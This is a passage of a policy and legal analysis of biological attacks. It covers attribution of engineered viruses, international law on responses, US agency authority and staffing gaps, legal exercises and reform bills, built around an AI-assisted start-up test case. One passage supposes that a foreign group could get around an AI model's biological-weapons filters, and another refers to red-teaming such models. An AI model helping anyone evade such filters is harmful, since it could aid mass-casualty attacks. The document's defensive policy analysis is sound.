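The 2001 anthrax letters show the limits of using science to trace a biological attack. The letters killed five people, and some officials and commentators first suspected Iraq. The FBI eventually traced the spores to a flask at a US Army laboratory in Maryland and concluded that a scientist there, Bruce Ivins, had mailed them. He died in 2008 before he could be tried. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from, even though investigators had the letters, a known strain and almost seven years to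 work.

An engineered virus may contain more clues about who made it, because scientists differ in the methods and genetic parts they prefer. In 2020 Alley and colleagues reported that software could pick the right laboratory out of more than 1,300 about 70% of the time. They tested it on plasmids, small circles of DNA that laboratories had shared publicly. That collection would not include a secret weapons program or a new start-up. An attacker could also imitate another laboratory's style, and a sequence designed by AI might reflect the model more than the person using it.

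A genetic match is therefore a lead that needs support from other evidence, such as DNA orders, chat logs, intercepted messages or a witness. In the test case, the most useful evidence would probably be in the United States, so investigators should search domestic records at least as thoroughly as foreign ones, even if the White House already has a suspect.

Even if a foreign laboratory made the virus, its government may not be legally responsible. To decide this, courts generally rely on articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own agencies, including officials who exceed their orders. It is responsible for the conduct of private people if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United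 States had financed and trained the Contra rebels but was not responsible for all their abuses, because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses were committed.

Under that test, a government would be responsible for a group's attack if it had ordered the release, but paying the group's salaries would not automatically make it responsible. A government that knew about the group and did nothing would have broken a different duty. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the same court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, though nobody had proved that Albania laid them. A lawyer should identify which duty the evidence shows the government broke, because the lawful response depends on it.

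No treaty sets a general standard of proof for attributing an attack to a state. The International Court of Justice has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence of the gravest charges. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), it rejected an American self-defense claim partly because the evidence did not prove that Iran had fired the missile. Governments usually have to decide sooner than a court would, and with evidence they can't publish, so they should at least state exactly how confident they are. For example, in October 2026 Britain told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that Russia had used the nerve agent Novichok, but said only that Russia had "highly likely" used the toxin epibatidine to poison Alexei Navalny (FCDO, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

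### Matching the response to the evidence

The options widen as the evidence improves.

| What the evidence supports | Main lawful responses | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone engineered the virus, but nobody knows who | Consultation under Article V, a UN investigation, requests for foreign records | No public accusation |
| A state may have sheltered the group responsible | A demand for arrests and access, a complaint to the Security Council, expulsion of diplomats, sanctions | Measures that would otherwise break international law need proof of a violation |
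| A state broke its obligations | Countermeasures, such as suspending duties under a trade agreement | No force; proportionate to the injury |
| A state or group deliberately carried out an armed attack, and force is needed to stop it or prevent another | Self-defense | Necessary and proportionate; immediate report to the Security Council |

Expelling diplomats or cutting aid is unfriendly but usually legal, so a state can do either without proving that the other state did anything wrong. These steps therefore suit the first weeks, when officials may have to back down.

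A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, but that a state may take to make another state stop or repair a violation. The injured state should first demand that the violation end and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It should choose measures it can reverse and can't use them simply to punish. If the United States suspended a trade agreement over the start-up's virus, the other country would have committed no violation, and the United States would owe it reparation.

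Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". No international court has ruled on a biological attack, but courts judge whether an act is an armed attack by its scale and effects. The deliberate release of a virus that killed thousands would almost certainly qualify, while a release that made a few people ill would be harder to classify. The United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense, but the International Court of Justice reserves that right for the gravest uses of force. An accidental leak from a foreign laboratory would probably not be an armed attack, even if it killed many people.

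Necessity may be the hardest requirement to meet. Bombing the laboratory that made a virus would not stop it if it were already spreading in American cities. The government would need evidence that the attacker had more of the virus or was planning another release, because self-defense does not include retaliation for its own sake. Bombing could also release whatever the laboratory held.

If a group acted alone, the United States would argue that it may use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. It relied on that argument in Syria in 2014, but many governments reject it. Consent from the country concerned or authorization from the Security Council would be a much stronger basis for using force.

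### Limits on a military or secret response

The United States could not respond with a biological weapon. VOA explains that the 1925 Geneva Protocol bans using biological weapons in war but not possessing them. The BWC bans possession "in any circumstances", including retaliation. The United States also considers itself bound by the ban under customary law. A conventional strike would have to comply with the law of war, so a civilian research institute would be a lawful target only if the enemy was using it for military purposes.

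Under the US Constitution, the President can repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must generally end their involvement after 60 days unless Congress approves it. Congress's 2001 authorization of force covers the groups behind the September 11 attacks, and presidents have interpreted it to include associated groups. It would not cover a foreign state or an unconnected group, so a longer campaign against either would need a new vote in Congress.

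If the President wanted to sabotage a foreign laboratory and conceal the American role, the covert action statute would probably apply. He would have to sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He would normally have to tell the congressional intelligence committees in advance, though in extraordinary circumstances he could tell only eight congressional leaders. A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute. The same international rules apply to a secret operation, and a mistaken attribution is harder to catch because fewer people review the evidence.

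### Whether engineered agents weaken deterrence

Governments have traditionally had two strong reasons not to use a contagious weapon: it could infect their own people, and the victim could strike back. Engineered agents may weaken both reasons. A state might think that nobody could trace a new virus to it. A terrorist group may have no territory to strike, and one that wants mass death would see uncontrolled spread as an advantage.

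The argument is strongest for such groups. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, apparently undeterred by the prospect of punishment. It failed because it could not make an effective biological weapon, and it then killed people with sarin. If AI reduces the expertise such a group needs, the threat of retaliation will not compensate for the loss of that barrier. DNA screening, disease surveillance and vaccines would do more because they make an attack more likely to fail.

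The argument is weaker for states. A government that designs a virus still has to employ scientists and buy equipment, and a leak or a purchase could expose it. The virus could also spread to its own population, and vaccinating them in advance might alert other countries. A government may hold back if it thinks there is a fair chance that its enemy will identify it and respond, even without proof that would stand up in court.

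Threatening severe retaliation is risky when attribution is uncertain. In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with their nonproliferation duties, but reserved the right to change that promise because of biological weapons. Such a warning may frighten a government that is considering an attack, but it also puts pressure on a President to act quickly after an outbreak, when the evidence is weakest. In the test case, a fast response against a foreign government would punish the wrong party while the start-up still had the virus.

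## Coordinating agencies and closing gaps in authority

American officials are more likely to blame the wrong country for the start-up's virus if agencies don't share their evidence. In the first days of the outbreak, three officials could each claim to be in charge. A 2006 statute puts the health secretary in charge of the federal medical response to public health emergencies. A 2003 presidential directive makes the homeland security secretary the main official for managing domestic emergencies and gives the Attorney General the lead in investigating terrorist crimes. All three claims are sound, but they could conflict at the laboratory, where the FBI would want to preserve a crime scene and CDC would want samples of the virus at once.

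### Who holds which job

The National Security Council (NSC) staff coordinate the departments and prepare decisions for the President. The White House science office writes research policy. Neither can usually order a private company to act, because Congress gave most of the relevant powers to the heads of departments. A White House official who wants a federal quarantine order has to get the health department to issue it.

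HHS holds the largest share of those powers, through its preparedness office, CDC, NIH and FDA. The Agriculture Department handles threats to crops and livestock and can order the destruction of infected animals. In the Commerce Department, the export bureau licenses shipments abroad and NIST sets screening standards. Homeland Security includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which manages disaster aid, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies protect essential systems.

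The FBI investigates, and each of its field offices has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator whom a DNA supplier can call. The intelligence agencies look mainly at foreign threats and face strict limits on collecting information about Americans, so they would probably know nothing about the start-up. Assistant Secretary Robert Kadlec leads biological defense policy at the Pentagon, and his plans include using AI to trace attacks, according to *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026). State laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to health officials, but the states pass those reports on to CDC mostly voluntarily.

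*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organizes its proposals by the stage of a biological threat instead of by department. Gaps in the law are easier to see when they are organized the same way.

| Stage | Lead agency | Binding authority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing an agent with AI | None | State laws on the largest AI developers | Small biological models |
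| Research | The funding agency, often NIH | Grant conditions | Laboratories that take no federal money |
| Buying DNA | NIST for standards | 2026 screening policy, a funding condition; California law from January 2027 | Private orders outside California's law |
| Holding an agent | CDC and the Agriculture Department | Select agent rules | Unlisted agents |
| Sending an agent or method abroad | Commerce | Export Administration Regulations | Most unlisted agents and published methods |
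| Detecting an outbreak | States, with CDC | State disease-reporting laws | No general duty on states to tell CDC |
| Investigating a crime | FBI | Biological weapons statutes | Reckless conduct without a weapons purpose |
| Containing an outbreak | States and HHS | State police power; Public Health Service Act | Untested power over DNA suppliers |
| Responding to a foreign attack | The President, with State and Defense | The Constitution and the War Powers Resolution | Slow and uncertain attribution |

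Only the first stage has no lead agency. Most of the other stages have one, but its authority is too limited, so naming a new leader would not by itself close the gap.

### Which offices still have staff

As many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of the Biden administration, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned, and at times nobody worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a part-timer from the research organization RAND and a junior fellow without a security clearance.

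Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute in December 2022. It had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* counts only Sara Brenner, who joined in July after the office had stood empty for about a year. The higher count may include Rachel Idowu, the NSC's director of bioresponse, who works with Brenner. The NSC's own biosecurity directorate had lost its last director, Gerald Parker, in mid-2025, according to The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*

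The cuts went beyond the White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that reorganizations broke up parts of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that handled biological threats. CDC has lost about 3,000 people, roughly a quarter of its staff, according to employees' union figures cited by The Straits Times. A White House spokesman denied that the country's capacity had shrunk and pointed to US help with the Ebola outbreak in central Africa.

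The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* gives a more sympathetic account of the reorganization. Moving pandemic work into the NSC put it beside the rest of biodefense, and earlier administrations also arranged these jobs in different ways. But the article also finds that too few people now do the work. The White House later issued new policies on dangerous research and DNA screening in 2026, both many months late. A small team can write policies slowly, but running a response day and night takes more people.

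Vacancies in senior posts can also cause legal trouble. On November 18, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed a CDC director, Erica Schwartz, but no US coordinator for global health security. The FDA has no confirmed commissioner, and the White House has withdrawn its nominee. CIDRAP's *White House pulls Heidi Overton's nomination for FDA chief* notes that Republicans have little time to confirm another before Democrats take over the Senate in January. Acting officials can sign most emergency documents, but a court may set aside an order if its signer did not lawfully hold the post. Lawyers should check the delegations now and recheck them whenever someone leaves.

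President Trump issued the first national biodefense strategy in 2018, when the White House acknowledged that agencies' programs had lacked central coordination. He put the health secretary in charge of carrying it out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases Strategy to Boost US Biodefense Enterprise*. President Biden's version, issued in October 2022, drew on the lessons of COVID-19, according to HSToday's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies*. A memorandum he signed with it shifted coordination toward the national security advisor. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council was still urging the White House to revise Biden's strategy, and no replacement appears to have come out since.

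The 2022 strategy is therefore still nominally in force, but it assigns tasks to offices that have since closed or lost their staff. It is also only a plan for the executive branch, so it does not give officials any power that Congress has withheld or impose any duty on the start-up.

### Why the 1986 framework misses deliberate misuse

The White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in 1986, when companies were preparing to sell genetically engineered crops and drugs. Officials decided that existing laws were enough to regulate these products and divided them among agencies by intended use. The FDA took drugs and most food, the Agriculture Department took plants and animal health, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and some other microorganisms. Updates in 1992 and 2017 kept this division.

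The framework works reasonably well for companies that want to sell a product, because they have to tell a regulator what the product is for and submit evidence that it is safe. A person who plans to release a virus is not seeking approval for a product and so has no reason to apply.

Even the reckless founders could stay outside it for a long time. Because they want to make a medicine, their regulator would be the FDA, which they would normally approach before testing the product on people. The EPA can regulate some engineered microorganisms, including viruses, that companies make for other commercial purposes, but it exempts most contained laboratory research from advance notice. The Agriculture Department has little authority over a virus that threatens only people. The project could therefore escape the notice of all three agencies even if they applied their rules correctly.

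Adding a security review to the framework would be a poor fix. These regulators judge safety from what applicants tell them, and few of their reviewers have the training or clearances to look for deception. A separate duty to notify the government before making certain agents would do more, because it would apply even to people who don't plan to sell a product.

### How far the 2024 finding on AI still holds

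In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported that the government had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research, production and use. This is still true of federal law. The Belfer Center also finds federal AI governance fragmented, slow and too dependent on voluntary restraint.

President Biden's reporting order was in effect when the department made its 2024 finding but no longer is, so federal oversight is now weaker in that respect. Since then, however, California has begun to regulate the largest developers, and New York will follow in January. The finding also did not mean that AI was outside the law, since the biological weapons statutes apply whatever tools a person uses. A lawyer who quotes the finding to Congress should give its date and mention the state laws.

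### Five questions for government lawyers

The "warning order" article ends with five questions for lawyers and policymakers:

- Do these threats get enough attention, money and staff?
- Is the law coherent and complete, so that officials have the powers they need?
- Do lawyers answer the hard questions of interpretation, or avoid them?
- Do officials know the process for making decisions, have they practiced it, and does it work?
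- Are lawyers ready to practice under the pressure of an emergency, with little time and incomplete facts?

The questions are based partly on a lawyer's professional duties. Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct requires competence, which includes the knowledge and preparation a matter reasonably needs. A comment to the rule tells lawyers to keep up with changes in the law and with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 2.1 lets lawyers advise on moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as law. The article sensibly cautions that lawyers should make clear which part of their advice is law and which is judgment.

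The Model Rules bind lawyers only where a state or another authority has adopted them, but nearly every state has a version. A 1998 statute applies state ethics rules to federal prosecutors. But the threat of discipline is unlikely to change lawyers' behavior much. The comment on technology is mainly about the tools lawyers use, and a bar authority would be very unlikely to punish a Pentagon lawyer for not knowing how DNA screening works.

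Another comment to Rule 1.1 allows a lawyer to advise outside their field in an emergency if consulting a specialist is impractical, but only as far as the situation reasonably requires. In a biological emergency, a lawyer who already has the right phone numbers can usually reach a specialist. A one-page list of experts at CDC, Commerce and the FBI may therefore improve competence more than a long training course.

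Rule 2.1 matters most when an action is lawful but unwise. A lawyer might conclude that the President can lawfully name a suspected country on the second day of the outbreak. The lawyer should also warn him that, a week later, the evidence may point to an American laboratory.

The five questions are a good agenda, but an agency can answer yes to all of them without proving anything. The question about resources would be much harder to evade if the agency had to name the people on duty this weekend. The answer to the question about process should include the date of the last exercise. Nobody is responsible for collecting the answers. The NSC could ask each department's general counsel for them every year and send the unresolved points to the Justice Department.

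The question about interpretation is probably the most valuable, because an agency can answer it without new money or a new statute. CDC could decide now whether a tube of synthetic DNA is an article it can ban under section 361. Agencies have reasons to stay silent, because a written answer limits what they can do later and a narrow one shows an attacker what the law doesn't cover. But if they stay silent, a supplier's lawyer could argue during an outbreak that the government has never claimed the power. A confidential legal opinion would avoid most of the risk of publication, though companies could not rely on it.

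### What past exercises found about authority

In June 2001 several research organizations ran Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in which former senior officials played the NSC during a smallpox attack. Former Senator Sam Nunn played the President, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The players argued over whether the federal government or the governors would control the National Guard and travel restrictions. The organizers concluded that federal and state priorities could conflict and that legal authority might be uncertain.

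HHS ran a much larger exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Nineteen federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part. The after-action report found that the laws putting HHS in charge of the federal response were insufficient and sometimes conflicted. Participants were also unsure what other agencies were supposed to do.

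HHS completed that report in January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading, so the findings came too late to change the law. In March the White House moved coordination of the response from HHS to FEMA, which fits the exercise's warning about unclear leadership. Officials in both exercises had much less reason to argue about the cause than they would with the start-up's virus, because Dark Winter began with an obvious attack and Crimson Contagion with a natural outbreak.

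### Running a legal exercise on the start-up

An exercise on the test case would take about a day. The players should be the lawyers who would clear the documents at HHS, Agriculture, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice, Defense, State and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, joined by lawyers from two state health departments, a DNA supplier and an AI developer. A virologist can answer factual questions, and an experienced litigator can argue for the companies and people who would object. The organizers should not tell the players whether the founders are reckless or mean harm.

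The players then face a series of timed decisions:

1. A supplier with only private customers calls the FBI about the start-up's order and asks whether to ship it. The players have 30 minutes to decide whether anyone can stop the sale.
2. The start-up's scientist gives the FBI a copy of the written warning. The players have 45 minutes to decide who can enter the laboratory, and on what evidence.
3. Hospitals in two states report an illness that no test identifies. The players have 20 minutes to name the lead official and the first documents to sign.
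4. A different supplier refuses to stop selling DNA that matches the virus. The players have 30 minutes to draft an order and defend it to someone playing a judge.
5. An intelligence report wrongly suggests that a foreign laboratory made the virus. The players have an hour to advise the President on what he can lawfully say and do.

For each decision, a recorder notes the official who would act, the section of law, the document, the supporting evidence and how long the answer took. "We would coordinate with HHS" does not count as an answer. The recorder also notes any power that two agencies claim or that no agency claims.

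On the first decision, players will probably find that nobody in the federal government can order the supplier to stop without evidence of a harmful purpose, and that the FBI can only ask. On the second, the FBI might get a warrant to enter if the scientist also suspects an attack. If the warning shows only recklessness, a state health officer may have a better legal basis for entering, depending on the state. Reaching these answers during an exercise gives players time to look for alternatives, such as asking the founders for permission to inspect.

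After the exercise, the organizers should sort the gaps by what would fix them. If officials have the power but were slow to use it, they need practice. If agencies disagree about what a statute means, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can give a written opinion. If nobody has the power, someone should draft a bill. Each gap needs a named owner and a deadline. A second exercise a year later can show whether anything has changed.

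The exercise's results would be sensitive, because a list of gaps could help an attacker. HHS marked its draft report on Crimson Contagion as not for disclosure, but the *New York Times* published it during the pandemic. Officials should keep the operational details secret but give Congress the legal findings, since only Congress can grant a missing power. An exercise also can't show how a real court would rule, though a lawyer playing a judge can expose a weak argument.

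### Sharing warnings with companies

In the test case, the AI developer might have the first sign of trouble and the DNA supplier might have the second. Government agencies would need both signs, and each company would do better if the other warned it.

Much of the information sharing between government and AI companies is now informal. OpenAI recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It had hosted more than 50 government experts at a meeting in July 2025, and it aims to give officials a special version of its model for biological defense. Such meetings are useful, but the company chooses what to reveal and whom to invite, and a competitor may reveal nothing.

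A regular forum would depend less on personal contacts. In January 2024, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, proposed a consortium of government, industry and universities to work on AI and biology. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) supported the idea in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* and suggested NIST as a possible host. At a November 2023 meeting of AI companies, officials and biosecurity experts, the Johns Hopkins participants had seen a strong need to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Hopkins and colleagues wanted the consortium to focus on pandemic risks and keep dangerous results from becoming public.

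Companies that want to share warnings may still fear that doing so will reveal trade secrets, lead to a lawsuit or look like collusion with a competitor. In 2015 Congress gave companies legal protection for sharing signs of cyberattacks, but it has passed nothing comparable for biological threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The two agencies could at least issue a similar statement on biological warnings without action by Congress.

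Classification can also keep the government from warning developers about threats. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group has found a way around a model's biological filters, the developer may have no employee with the clearance to hear it. The government cannot classify a developer's own test results unless it gains some control over them, perhaps through a contract, because a 2009 executive order limits classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

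Officials can often share a classified warning with a company by writing an unclassified version that includes what the company needs to act and omits how the government learned of the threat. An engineer may only need to know which type of request to block. For harder cases, each leading AI developer and large DNA supplier should have a few employees with security clearances whom officials can reach at night. State health officers need the same arrangement because they may have to close a laboratory based on a federal warning.

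Agencies also have trouble sharing information with each other. Grand jury material is secret, but prosecutors can disclose it to officials who need it to prevent or respond to a terrorist threat. That exception applies much more clearly to a planned release than to a reckless accident. Until the FBI knows whether the release was planned, it would do better to get the start-up's records with a search warrant where it can, because grand jury secrecy generally does not cover evidence that investigators obtain independently of the grand jury. Health officials could then see the records without waiting for a court to approve the disclosure.

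### Comparing the proposals for reform

S. 3741, the Senate screening bill, contains the most modest structural proposal. It would require an assessment of federal biosecurity authorities and a plan to streamline oversight and fill gaps, according to Mondaq. The executive branch would then have to start carrying out the plan within existing law. The bill would also set up a testing program at NIST, where officials could try biosecurity tools before writing rules about them.

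A review costs little and does not disrupt agencies that work well, but it could become another report nobody acts on. Because the plan is limited to existing law, it could settle a dispute between HHS and FEMA but could not regulate the privately funded start-up. Congress could make the review more useful by requiring the agencies to name the responsible official at each stage and to submit draft legislation for every power they lack.

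Putting one person or agency in charge is a bolder idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that no single agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. The Atlantic Council wants the national security advisor to lead, with a larger staff. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2026) proposes a White House Office of Biopreparedness with authority over budgets, along with a unit under the intelligence director and a new biosecurity group at the Commerce Department. Supporters of a single leader have disagreed about who it should be. In 2015, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, now part of the Atlantic Council, wanted the Vice President to lead.

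A single leader is most useful in an emergency, when somebody has to decide within an hour whether the FBI or CDC enters a laboratory first. Having one also lets Congress and the public know whom to hold responsible. But the current national security advisor, Marco Rubio, is also Secretary of State, according to KFF. He would have little time for biological threats. A full-time deputy with authority to settle disputes between agencies would be more practical.

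Opponents doubt that one organization could do the work well. Participants in a workshop at a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory research center favored different strategies for different sectors over a single biosecurity strategy (CGSR, 2026). Mauroni (2026), in *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, complains that reformers ignore how the government already handles biological threats and offer ideas that "sound impressive but ultimately change nothing".

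Mauroni's complaint is too sweeping, since the Crimson Contagion exercise revealed confusion about who was in charge, but it is a fair objection to merging agencies. Veterinarians, virologists and export lawyers learn their work inside specialized offices, and many might leave during a merger. A large security agency might also treat ordinary scientists as suspects, which would discourage them from reporting accidents. These risks are much smaller if a White House official coordinates the agencies and the experts stay in their current offices.

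The biotechnology commission's main structural proposal is closer to that model. In its April 2025 report, the commission urged Congress to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House to bring departments together on research, regulation and security. The office could notice when two agencies make conflicting demands on the same company. But its larger purpose would be to help American biotechnology grow faster than China's, so its officials might give little weight to a warning that would slow a promising company. Congress could reduce this conflict between growth and safety by giving a separate official the final say on catastrophic risks.

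In 2024 the commission had also suggested an independent group to assess risks from AI and biology. Hopkins and colleagues replied that officials should decide which models and dangers the group would cover before choosing its members. They went further than the commission in wanting mandatory biological safety tests for highly capable models. They were also cautious about the commission's proposed national network of cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments for remote customers. They wanted the network to verify its users and log completed experiments from the start, because an attacker without laboratory skills might otherwise be able to use the robots to do the work.

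Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 would rely on the Department of Homeland Security instead. According to the National Law Review, H.R. 10569 (S. 5502 in the Senate) would give the department 45 days to develop and execute a plan for protecting biotechnology and biomanufacturing as critical infrastructure. The department would identify the companies involved, bring them into existing industry councils and draw up plans to update its national strategies by September 30, 2027. Within two years of updating its national plan, it would check for remaining gaps. The bill would not create a new infrastructure sector. The companion bill on genetic data, H.R. 10568 (S. 5522 in the Senate), would also have CISA train federal staff to protect that data.

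These bills could improve information sharing. A 2002 law already exempts information about the security of critical infrastructure from public records requests when companies voluntarily give it to the Department of Homeland Security. Biotechnology companies might report break-ins and stolen data more readily if they knew the law covered them. Suspicious customer orders are less clearly related to infrastructure security, so Congress should say whether the law also protects reports about them.

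The main weakness of the infrastructure bills is that they treat biotechnology companies as possible victims, but in the test case the danger comes from the company itself. CISA might help the start-up protect the design of its virus from hackers. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it passes them.

The proposals address different failures, so they are not alternatives. A White House deputy could speed up the response to an outbreak, and the infrastructure bills could make companies less vulnerable to theft. Only the review in S. 3741 would look for missing powers across the whole field, so the new Congress has good reason to keep it in any merged screening bill. Congress can act before the review on gaps that officials have already acknowledged, such as privately funded research. Congress created the pandemic office by statute, but the office still stood empty for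 about a year. Any law creating a new structure should therefore require the President to tell Congress promptly when a key biodefense post falls vacant and to name who will do the job in the meantime.
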